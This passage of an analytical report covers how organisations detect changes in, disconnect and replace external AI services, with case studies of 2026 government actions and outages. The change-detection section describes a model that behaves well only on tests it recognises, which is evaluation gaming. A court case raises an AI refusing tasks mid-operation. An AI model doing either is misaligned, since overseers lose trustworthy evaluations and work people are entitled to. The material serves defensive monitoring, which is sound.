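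Attestation would have exposed the misrouting at Anthropic if the signed statement had covered each server's settings. It would have helped less with the compiler bug. The customer would have seen a new software fingerprint in late August, but if the provider updates its software every few days, most new fingerprints are routine, and the customer still has to test the answers to learn which updates matter.

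### What the tests can't find

A fixed set of prompts tests only the inputs it contains. Running the same 200 prompts every day for a year produces 73,000 answers, but they cover only 200 questions. If a new version of the model mishandles reports about frozen valves and none of the prompts mentions one, the tests will miss the problem, and the utility will discover it only when those reports arrive in winter.

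Fresh prompts help detect a change, but slowly. With 200 new prompts a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 ordinary requests would appear about once every 50 days. That single bad answer wouldn't trigger a statistical alarm, because the utility already expects eight bad answers a day.

A system that recognises a test can answer it normally. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends known exam questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A test that sends the single letter "x" every hour would be even easier to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think that a provider caught treating tests differently would suffer more than one that had only changed its model. This argument is reasonable for large companies but weak for anonymous resellers, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who has altered the model and has no reputation to protect. It also doesn't apply when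 the model itself behaves well only on tests it recognises, and such a model could pass the provider's own evaluations too.

The utility can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them with the same credential, in the same format and at the same hours as real requests. A burst of 200 alarm logs would stand out, because the alarm program sends at most three requests a day.

A water utility that uses a model to plan its pumping can also track the results. If the electricity used for each million litres pumped rises by 5% while demand and reservoir levels stay normal, the model's plans may have got worse. The provider can't single out this test for special treatment, because it covers all the utility's traffic. But a change in the results takes time to detect and can have other causes, such as a worn pump.

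### What this means for the four views

Keeping external AI out of the control path reduces the need to detect changes quickly. If the model gets worse, its drafts get worse, but the utility's fixed rules and physical limits still apply. The remaining danger is a gradual decline in quality. A planner who approves drafts by habit may not notice if the share of bad ones rises from 2% to 4%, so the utility still needs to check a sample independently.

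These tests matter most in the gateway approach, because the service acts before anyone reviews its answers. The gateway is a convenient place to run them, since it already holds the credentials and records. But an operator shouldn't widen the permitted range of pump speeds just because a model has passed every test for a year, since the tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in the unusual conditions where that range would matter.

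An operator that runs a frozen version on its own machines needs statistical tests mainly when it considers a new version. Xu and Wu's results suggest comparing the two versions question by question before approving the change. An operator that uses a cloud company's hosted copy has less protection because the company can still change the format or the routing.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an audit of a named model may no longer apply if the provider silently changes what runs under that name. A public supervisor that approved a model in March would need to know whether customers were still using the same one in June.

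A supervisor could use log-probabilities to check all 189 endpoints for model changes every hour. This would cost about $26 a year, or $0.14 per endpoint, not counting staff. A supervisor with legal powers could also demand the explanations that providers refused to give the researchers. Providers that won't publish log-probabilities for fear of revealing their designs could supply them to the supervisor alone.

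## When to disconnect a provider, and how long it takes

A fall in test scores or a strange tool call gives an operator reason to suspect a problem but seldom proves one. Finding the cause may take days, and meanwhile the operator has to decide whether to leave the service connected. Staff who have practised can cut the connection in minutes, but removing a service from everything that depends on it can take more than six months, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

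### How sure an operator needs to be

Let p be the probability that the provider is compromised, H the harm it does each hour if it is compromised and stays connected, and D the hourly cost of doing without it. "Compromised" here covers anything that makes the service dangerous to use, such as an intruder, a tampered model or an agent that has left its task. Staying connected costs an average of pH an hour, and disconnecting costs D. Disconnection therefore pays when

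p > D ÷ H

Suppose a bank uses an external model to block suspicious card payments. Without the model, the bank's simpler rules miss some fraud and refuse some valid payments, which costs $20,000 an hour. If criminals controlled the model, they could get their own payments approved and take $2 million an hour. The bank should disconnect when the probability that criminals control the model exceeds $20,000 ÷ $2 million, or 1%. It should therefore disconnect even if it is 98% sure that they don't.

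If the bank disconnects whenever the probability reaches 2%, about 49 in 50 disconnections will turn out to be unnecessary. Managers have to accept this in advance, because staff who are blamed for a false alarm will wait too long to disconnect the next time.

The better the bank's monitoring, the stronger the evidence from a single alert. If its detector raises 20 false alerts for each true one, an alert means about a 5% probability that the provider is compromised, which is enough to act on. With 1,000 false alerts for each true one, the probability is only about 0.1%, and the bank should look for other evidence first. Suppose it then finds a shift in the model's answers that is 20 times as likely if the provider is compromised as if it is not. If the two signs are independent, the odds of a compromise rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which is high enough to justify disconnecting.

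When to disconnect depends on the fallback as well as the alert. Suppose the bank has never tested its simpler rules, and there is a 10% chance that switching to them stops all card payments, at a cost of $1 million an hour. That risk adds $100,000 to D and raises the threshold from 1% to 6%. If regular tests cut the chance of failure to 0.1%, the risk adds only $1,000. If the tests also help staff improve the rules, so that running on them costs $5,000 an hour instead of $20,000, D falls to $6,000 and the threshold to 0.3%. The bank can then act on a suspicion one-twentieth as strong as it would need with untested rules, and it loses much less when the suspicion is wrong.

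Limits on what the service can do raise the threshold for disconnecting it. If the water utility's local controllers follow a stored schedule, doing without the pump-speed service might cost $40 an hour in extra electricity. If a hostile service could do $20,000 of damage an hour, disconnecting is worthwhile once the probability that the service is hostile exceeds 0.2%. Limits on pump speeds and reservoir levels might cut that damage to $4,000 an hour, which would raise the threshold to 1%. The utility could then investigate for longer before disconnecting.

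Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and an estimate of p can easily be wrong by a factor of five. The formula is still useful when the estimate is far from the threshold. If staff put the probability at 10% and the threshold is 1%, they don't need a better estimate before acting.

The hourly rates can also mislead because they may not stay constant. Disconnecting often becomes more disruptive over time, since a stored pumping schedule that works on Tuesday may not suit a hot weekend. The harm from staying connected, however, may come all at once. The intruder who used Drift's credential exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so disconnecting an hour later would have protected none of them. When the likely harm is theft, the first response has to be automatic.

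An attacker who can't break into the bank's provider could also exploit a low threshold by faking enough warning signs to make the bank disconnect and lose $20,000 an hour. A cheap fallback is the best defense here too, because it makes the attack hardly worth the effort.

### Steps short of disconnection

An operator can often remove most of the danger without losing the whole service. Suppose the bank makes the model read-only, so it can flag payments for staff but can't approve or block any. This costs $4,000 an hour and prevents 90% of the harm. The table gives the average hourly cost of each choice.

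| Probability of compromise | Stay connected | Read-only | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |

In general, a step that costs d an hour and prevents a share r of the harm is worth taking when p > d ÷ (rH). For the read-only step, the threshold is about 0.2%. Moving from read-only to full disconnection costs another $16,000 an hour and prevents the remaining $200,000 of harm, so it is worth doing only when p is above 8%. A good intermediate step lets the bank act earlier and still disconnect less often.

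The weak point is the 90%. If the intruder wants to steal data, making the model read-only prevents almost nothing, because the data still goes to the provider. The right step depends on what staff suspect, and the water utility could set out its choices like this:

| Step | Who may order it | When it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the service read-only | The duty engineer, or the gateway automatically | Strange tool calls, or an unexplained change in the answers | The provider still receives data |
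| Require approval for every action | The shift manager, who has to find the staff | A small decline in quality, when the service is still useful | Tired staff may approve bad actions |
| Suspend one use | The duty engineer or the security officer | A stolen credential or a faulty program | The other uses still rely on the same provider |
| Disconnect the provider | The security officer and the operations manager together, or either one if the other can't be reached in ten minutes | A break-in at the provider or an intermediary | The same service may be running inside vendor products |
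| End the contract | The chief executive | Repeated failures, or a legal order | The provider may still hold the utility's data |

Human approval works only in the short term for the pumps, because reviewing 96 plans a day takes hours. An outage requires few of these steps, since software can automatically switch to a substitute if one is ready.

Reducing a provider's access should require less approval than restoring it. A duty engineer on a night shift can't wait for a committee while reservoirs drain, so one person should be able to make the service read-only without asking anyone. Restoring write access can wait until morning and should require two people, because an intruder may have persuaded or impersonated one of them.

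The operations manager has a say in full disconnection because the security officer may not know what the plant is doing. Cutting off the AI service while crews are repairing a main could leave part of a town without water. The manager and the officer should agree in advance which operations have to finish before disconnection and how long it can wait for each.

### The disconnection procedure

Suppose the provider announces on a Thursday morning that intruders have been inside its systems since Monday. The utility decides to disconnect and works through these steps:

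1. **Stop the agents.** Hand the pumps to the local controllers first, so that no station is left halfway through a change. Then end every running task and prevent new ones from starting.
2. **Disable the gateway route.** This stops the utility's own programs from sending requests to the provider.
3. **Revoke credentials in both directions.** Cancel the keys that the utility uses at the provider, and every login or token that the provider holds for the utility's systems. End sessions that are already open.
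4. **Block the provider's addresses.** The firewall should refuse connections that start on either side.
5. **Find the service inside vendor products.** Ask each vendor which models its products use, and check the firewall's records for calls that nobody can explain.
6. **Keep the logs.** Turn off automatic deletion at once, copy the records somewhere the service could never reach, and ask the provider and any intermediaries to keep theirs.
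7. **Check the actions already taken.** Start from the last moment when staff are confident that the service was sound.
8. **Set terms for reconnection.** Write them down before people start asking for the service back.

Staff who have rehearsed the first four steps can finish them in minutes. They can do some of the other steps at the same time, and in particular they shouldn't leave the logs until after the search of vendor products.

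### Why blocking the API is not enough

Blocking the API stops only the requests that the utility itself sends. Other kinds of access can survive:

| Access that survives | Why the block misses it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's login to the maintenance database | The provider's servers start the connection | Revoking the login and ending its sessions |
| A stolen copy of the utility's API key | The thief calls the provider from another network | Cancelling the key at the provider |
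| A temporary credential issued just before the cut | It works until it expires | Ending the session, or waiting for the credential to expire |
| An AI feature inside a pump controller | It calls the vendor's cloud with the vendor's own key | Switching off the feature or blocking that vendor |
| The same model bought through a reseller | It has a different address | Disabling the reseller's route |
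| A job that an agent scheduled for next week | It runs inside the utility's own systems | Finding the job and cancelling it |

The Drift theft shows how much the first row can matter. A customer that had blocked only its own traffic to Drift's AI would still have lost its data, because the intruder had access until Drift's credentials stopped working.

Blocking addresses is the least precise step. A provider may share a delivery network with unrelated companies, so a broad block can disable something the utility needs, such as a weather service. That is one reason to revoke credentials before relying on the firewall; a revoked key doesn't work, whatever address it is used from.

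Searching vendor products usually takes longest because the utility has to wait for other companies to answer. A vendor may not know which model one of its own suppliers uses. Until a vendor replies, the utility can block internet access for that vendor's product if the product works without it.

### Checking what the service has already done

In the three days since Monday, the pump-speed service has sent 288 plans, and the maintenance service may have written up to 750 draft orders. Most of the pump plans stopped mattering when the local controllers took over, but a bad maintenance order can still do harm next Tuesday if a crew follows it and removes the wrong valve. Staff should therefore first check orders that planners have approved but crews haven't carried out, and then records that the maintenance service changed, because later decisions may rely on them.

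The provider's logs can help if they still exist. Anthropic's default retention period is 30 days, so a utility that asks for its logs after five weeks may find none left. A customer with zero retention has only its own records.

Before reconnecting the service, the utility might require an explanation of the cause, new credentials, and results on its 200 test prompts that match the old baseline. The service would then be read-only for two weeks. If the provider can't explain what happened, staff still apply the original formula by estimating the remaining probability of compromise and comparing it with D ÷ H, using the current limits and fallback.

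### Why a kill switch does not contain an incident

A kill switch carries out only the first step of the disconnection procedure, which is to stop the model from producing more output. It doesn't cancel a stolen credential, correct a false maintenance record or remove a program that an agent installed on another machine. If an intruder is stealing with the provider's logins rather than through the model, the switch may not interrupt the theft.

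A sudden disconnection can also make the investigation harder. It may erase the working memory that showed what an agent was about to do, or leave a database partly updated. People may then relax because the visible problem has gone.

The switch is still useful when an agent itself is causing damage, because stopping the agent within seconds can prevent most of that damage. Staff should press the switch early, then treat the incident as open until they have revoked the credentials and checked the agent's actions.

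### The order to remove Claude

The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 shows how long disconnection takes when a service is already part of daily work. Most of the dates below come from the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The April date comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the parallel case.

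| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk |
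| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the president's order and one of the two designations |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 1 September | The 180 days end |

Some civilian agencies acted within hours. On 27 February, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform that serves other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of that week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks.

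These are the dates when employees lost access. Cutting off access is much easier than removing every dependence, and an agency can block a chatbot without knowing which of its suppliers use the same model. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. An internal State Department message also called for removing Anthropic as a subcontractor.

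The Pentagon couldn't cut access so quickly without losing tools it was using in operations. A March Reuters report in Air Force Times describes Claude as the first AI model approved for classified military networks. It also says the military had used Claude to support operations during the conflict with Iran and was still using it after the ban.

The six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with Under Secretary Emil Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Keeping Claude for another 180 days made sense only if the Pentagon considered sabotage improbable or thought that losing the model at once would do more harm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon had similarly contradicted itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude while barring contractors from using it.

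### Why the Pentagon needed more than six months

Early estimates of how long the Pentagon would need ranged from three to 18 months. The upper figure came from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

Certification was only part of the work. Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, analyzes intelligence for the military and helps it choose targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to switch models and rebuild parts of its software.

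Staff resistance slowed the change too. Air Force Times reported that some employees were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers didn't want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One contractor said IT staff hated the order because they had finally got people comfortable with AI.

Some of the delay was reasonable, because an office that moved quickly risked paying twice, once to remove Claude and again to bring it back if the dispute was settled. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly because a settlement seemed likely before the deadline. Michael himself emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". Contractors faced the same choice, and some considered winding down their use of Claude in a way that would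 let them return to it.

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day period ended, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He also said the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

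However, the BBC reported that Claude was still in Maven around the end of September. Both accounts could be partly right, because Maven has many workflows and Palantir also holds related contracts with other national security agencies. Michael had a reason to present the change as a success, and it isn't clear whether the 90% was a share of systems, users or tasks. The safest conclusion is that a very well-funded customer missed a six-month deadline by at least nine days and probably by several weeks.

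The deadline's legal force had also become uncertain. Judge Lin's order of 26 March blocked one designation but let the Pentagon move to other AI companies by lawful means. The other designation remained in force, and the law firm A&O Shearman warned contractors that they still had duties under it. The two courts' positions could therefore be used to justify either delaying or hurrying.

### What counts as removing a service

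Hegseth's announcement on 27 February barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law supported so broad a ban. By then, trade associations were reporting cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members didn't know what to do about products made with Claude's help.

The government described a much narrower rule when it explained the designation to Judge Lin, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

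When an operator orders a provider removed, the order needs to define "removed" on the first day. It might mean ending direct access to the provider's model, replacing every product that contains the model, or also replacing code that the model wrote. The right scope depends on the reason for the order. Code that the model wrote last year still works if the provider has gone bankrupt, but it needs an inspection if intruders tampered with the model.

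### The courts on less intrusive measures

The Pentagon excluded the provider without first trying lesser measures, and the two courts treated that choice differently. The law before Judge Lin requires the defense secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell congressional committees which measures the Pentagon considered and why they wouldn't work.

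Judge Lin found that Hegseth had given no reasoning for this conclusion. The record contained no discussion of a milder option, and the six notices to Congress were identical and left out the required discussion. The four-page risk memo was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin inferred that Hegseth had never properly considered the alternatives.

The Pentagon had milder options. It could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. According to an article in Lawfare, the government could also have told its main contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on specific contracts. Government lawyers argued that ordinary powers wouldn't address the risk from subcontractors, but Judge Lin noted that this problem did not appear in the risk memo.

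The 2018 law before the appeals court requires the same written finding about less intrusive measures. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) nevertheless upheld the exclusion. It found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk, whether the Pentagon or its contractors used it. The majority cited the restrictions trained into the model and a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

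This reasoning favours a complete break. If the danger is that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, any remaining military use carries some of that danger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". But the argument is much weaker for work that can wait. A refusal to summarise a report delays the work by a few minutes, so the Pentagon could have removed Claude from targeting first and kept using it for office work.

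The courts also differed on how much explanation they expected from the government. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, notes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security. Judge Lin accepted that deference was due but still wanted evidence of the reasoning. Her approach seems better suited to this case, because a government that can allow six months for removal has time to write down why a smaller step wouldn't work. In an emergency, it would have to do so afterwards.

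Neither law applies to a water utility, which mainly needs a contract that lets it suspend the service. The utility could still adopt the requirement by having staff write a short note on which smaller steps they considered. The note would help the next shift decide when to restore access and make it harder for a manager to present a commercial dispute as a safety problem.

### What a policy dispute can show

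A disagreement over contract terms, not a malfunction, led to the removal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's view that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, but she didn't find that Claude had failed either. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over its restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about the model's performance.

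The case is therefore good evidence about replacing a working service but weak evidence about containing a dangerous one. The Pentagon didn't have to expel an intruder or work out which of Claude's past answers an attacker had corrupted. Anthropic couldn't reach the deployed models, so the Pentagon had no live connection from the company to cut. A customer of an ordinary API would have had to do all of this and find a replacement.

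The six-month phase-out also doesn't show how fast the Pentagon could have moved in an emergency. Staff who thought Claude was the best tool had little reason to hurry, and many would probably have cooperated sooner if Claude had started inventing targets. The Pentagon had advantages that most operators lack, including a cooperative provider, several large AI companies competing for the work, and enough money to run old and new systems side by side.

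In an emergency, the Pentagon would have had to stop using Claude before finding a replacement. In March, Reuters reported a small example of what that might be like. An official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

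## Whether a substitute works when the provider is gone

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel had a slow substitute, but it was already on their machines and they knew how to use it. Many substitutes are planned but not ready to use. A bank may have a contract with a second AI provider but find, when it needs the service, that its account has a low usage limit, the second model formats its answers differently, or the second provider is down too.

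### How failover works

Failover means switching to another model, provider or manual process when the first is unavailable. An AI gateway can reroute API calls within seconds, as long as it detects that the provider has failed.

One way to test a substitute is a health check, a small request that the gateway sends at regular intervals. The simplest check shows only that a server is running. A better one sends a short question with a known answer along the same route as real traffic, because a server can keep running while the model behind it returns nonsense.

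The gateway also needs a timeout, the longest it will wait for an answer. If the timeout is too short, the gateway will cut off calls on busy days that would have been answered. If it is too long, unanswered calls pile up when the provider is down. A bank that makes a million calls a day sends about 12 a second, so with a 30-second timeout, roughly 350 calls would be waiting before the first one timed out.

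A circuit breaker prevents this pile-up. Normally it is closed, like an electrical circuit, and calls pass through. After, say, 20 failed calls in a row, it opens, and the gateway sends everything straight to the substitute without waiting for more timeouts. After 30 seconds, the breaker lets one test call through to the original provider. If that call succeeds, traffic returns gradually; otherwise the breaker waits again, usually for longer.

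The breaker's settings have to suit the traffic. The water utility's pump-speed service makes one request every fifteen minutes, so a breaker that opens after five failures would take an hour to react. The utility is better off with a health check every minute and a rule that switches the pumps to the local controllers after one missed plan.

Retries can also repeat an action. If a tool call raises a pump's speed by 10% and the confirmation gets lost, a retry raises the speed by another 10%. A command that sets the speed to 60% is safe to send twice. For maintenance orders, a unique number on each request lets the office system discard duplicates.

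### When the switch itself fails

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five ways that gateways to several providers can fail. Two come from the paper's own tests against a simulated provider, and three come from public bug reports about LiteLLM, the open-source gateway that attackers compromised in March.

The first experimental case is a retry storm. A simulated provider had a momentary fault while 100 agents were running at once. Every agent waited the same fixed time and retried at the same instant, which exceeded the provider's rate limit, so most of them failed and retried together again. A quarter of the requests never succeeded. The remedy is to make each program wait a random time, with an upper limit that grows after each failure, for example from one second to two, then four. A circuit breaker at the gateway also helps by blocking calls that are unlikely to succeed.

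Providers have the same problem inside their own systems. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 20 April to an overloaded login system. Retries, caching and routing had made a temporary fault worse, and OpenAI planned to improve its circuit breakers and retry behaviour.

The other fault that Pandey and Singh found in their own tests produced no error messages, unlike a retry storm. Their test software kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store and passed them to the substitute provider when the first one failed. With five conversations at a time, almost everything worked. With 100, only about 28% of conversations continued correctly, because the substitute was receiving pieces of other people's conversations. Every request still returned a success code. In a hospital, the same fault could put one patient's history into a question about another. The bug was in the test software,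 but any gateway that keeps histories in a shared store could have it.

Tool calls can also get mixed up. When a model streams its answer in pieces, each piece is numbered to show which tool call it belongs to. LiteLLM gave every piece from one type of model server the number zero, so the receiving program joined separate calls into one. Commands for two pumps would become a single garbled text. A strict program would reject it, but in the reported case the program saved the text and failed only on the next turn, which sent the developers looking for a network fault. The utility can avoid this bug by requesting each pump plan whole instead of streamed.

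The two remaining faults can stop the gateway from handling requests. In one, a health check made a slow database query and blocked all other traffic while it waited. In the other, the gateway counted requests in progress to enforce a limit on each key, but didn't reduce the count when a provider returned an error. After enough errors, the count reached the limit and the gateway refused all new requests on that key, even when nothing was running. Errors are most common during an outage, so this fault is most likely to appear when the operator needs the gateway to switch providers.

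These five cases show that success codes and response times are not enough to judge whether failover works, and that a test with five users may be a poor guide to a day with a hundred. Five cases are too few to estimate how often failover breaks.

### The same request, a different model

A gateway can translate a request into another provider's format, as PayPal's does, but it can't make the second model respond the same way. The utility's standing instruction is to list the alarms that need a person's attention. One model might list twelve and another sixty, and both would be following the instruction.

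Small differences matter more when software reads the answer. Suppose the first model gives a pump speed as 60, meaning 60% of full speed, and the substitute gives it as 0.6. Software that reads 0.6 as a percentage would send a command to slow the pump almost to a stop. The utility's limit of 10% per change would block that command, so nothing would burst or run dry, but the utility would still have no working substitute.

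The alarm log runs to 60,000 tokens on an ordinary night and 112,500 after a storm. A substitute model that accepts at most 100,000 tokens would pass every routine test but fail after a storm, when staff most want a summary. A substitute may also refuse to answer a question about chlorine dosing that the original model answered.

Switching in the middle of an agent's task is harder still. The substitute can receive a record of the earlier steps, but usually not the first model's reasoning, so it may repeat a step or abandon a sensible plan. It is generally safer to stop the task, check which actions went through, and start again from there. After a switch, the gateway should keep using the substitute for a set period. If it switches back and forth every fifteen minutes, one model may fill a reservoir for evening demand and the other may then drain it to save electricity.

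### Testing the substitute beforehand

The utility can start by testing the substitute on the 200 prompts it already uses to detect changes in the model. The substitute's answers must be acceptable under the same rules, but they don't have to match the first model's. If the first model gets 192 right and the substitute 184, managers can decide before an outage whether eight more errors are tolerable for a few days. A perfect score would not rule out failures, because a model that fails on 1.5% of such prompts would still pass all 200 about one time in twenty.

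The test also has to include staff and accounts. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for an engineer. The bank has to run this test at full volume, because a new account may allow only one call a second when the bank needs twelve.

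Permission to use a substitute is also best settled early. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a substitute may need its own validation and a new review of customer commitments, data restrictions and sector rules. A hospital that starts this review on the day of an outage probably won't finish it before the outage ends.

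A simple way to keep a substitute ready is to use it regularly. The bank could send one call in fifty to the second provider, about 20,000 a day, which would expose an expired key or a changed format within minutes. However, two companies would then hold the bank's data. Full drills are still necessary, but managers shouldn't put too much trust in a run of successful ones. A failover system that fails one time in five has about a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row.

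### The arithmetic of shared causes

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that, by the providers' own figures, Anthropic's API was available 99.5% of the time and OpenAI's 99.94% in the 90 days to early September 2026. At 99.5%, a service is down for about 44 hours a year.

Suppose the bank has two providers, each available 99.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of the time, which is about 13 minutes a year.

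Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes out both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If u is the share of time that each provider is down and b is the part of it with a shared cause, then

share of time both are down ≈ bu + ((1 − b)u)²

With u at 0.5% and b at 10%, the first term gives 4.4 hours a year and the second about 11 minutes, so both providers are down at once for about 4.6 hours a year. Even this modest shared cause makes their combined downtime about 21 times what it would be if their outages were independent.

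Adding a third provider would hardly help. If the shared cause takes out all three, the 4.4 hours remain, and the bank saves only the 11 minutes. Choosing a second provider that uses different data centres would save more than two hours if that halved the shared part.

Faulty failover causes as much downtime as a cause of failure shared by both providers. If failover breaks one time in ten, the bank loses roughly another four hours of service a year even though the substitute is working. It therefore makes sense to test failover before paying for a third provider.

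### April and September 2026

The evidence that several AI services failed at once on 20 April is weak. Moorhouse (2026) claimed in *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* that all the major AI services were failing, relying on Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. People often report the wrong service, or report one because they have read that another is down. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* described minor spikes at Claude and Gemini while most other services stayed stable. OpenAI's own account covers about an hour and three-quarters of trouble with ChatGPT and with logging in to its other products. It doesn't list failed API calls, so an operator's programs may have kept working while its staff couldn't log in to change a key.

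The September outages are much better documented. On the morning of 3 September, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. OpenAI's log entry opens fifteen minutes later than the start time Ticong used, which would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes. One customer's status page for its staff and students, Duke University's *AI* (2026), also shows trouble with both OpenAI and Claude that morning. Google reported no outage of Gemini, although some users complained about the service.

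The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a shared cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes an apology from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and Ticong reports that the company blamed its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses SpaceXAI's machines. It agreed in May to take all the capacity of one Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists it as a user of a second. But Anthropic referred only to infrastructure problems, and nobody has confirmed that the Memphis fault caused them.

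The cause of OpenAI's outage is less clear. The company blamed a routing error. ITPro mentions speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Others blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's official history.

The overlap could also be a coincidence. If three services were each completely down 0.5% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, so a 93-minute overlap would look very suspicious. But incident logs also include partial failures, which are far more common. If each service had some trouble 3% of the time, chance alone would produce about 14 minutes of triple overlap a year, and one long overlap would be bad luck but not extraordinary.

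Whatever the cause that morning, a bank with Claude as its main model and Grok as its substitute would have had contracts with two competing companies but possibly a single point of failure in Memphis. Customers can ask each provider which data centres, cloud companies and network routes serve their account. The answer may change within months, as Anthropic's did in May.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

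An outage usually ends the same day, but a government order may last longer. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, so it disabled both for every customer that day, without notice.

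The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to about 200 selected users. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names two of them, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been due to join the programme but learned that it would get no access. Access seems to have depended more on nationality and earlier arrangements than on need.

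On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, although customers who used Fable through other companies' clouds waited longer.

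The reported harm was mostly to security work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) says that some analysts at the National Security Agency lost the model because of the government's order, though the agency may still have had earlier versions. It also cites an official's account that the agency's red teams, which test its networks by attacking them, lost Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked for the ban to end because it took the best models away from people who fix software.

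None of these accounts describes a plant or hospital that had to stop operating. But Anthropic withdrew the two models only three days after releasing them on 9 June, so few critical systems could have come to depend on them. The case is strong evidence of how fast a service can vanish, but little evidence of what happens when a utility loses a model it has used for two years.

Customers whose software automatically adopts the newest model are most at risk from such a short-lived release. They could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether aliases, routing rules or fallback settings still pointed to the suspended models. For example, a gateway might have listed Fable 5 as the substitute for another model.

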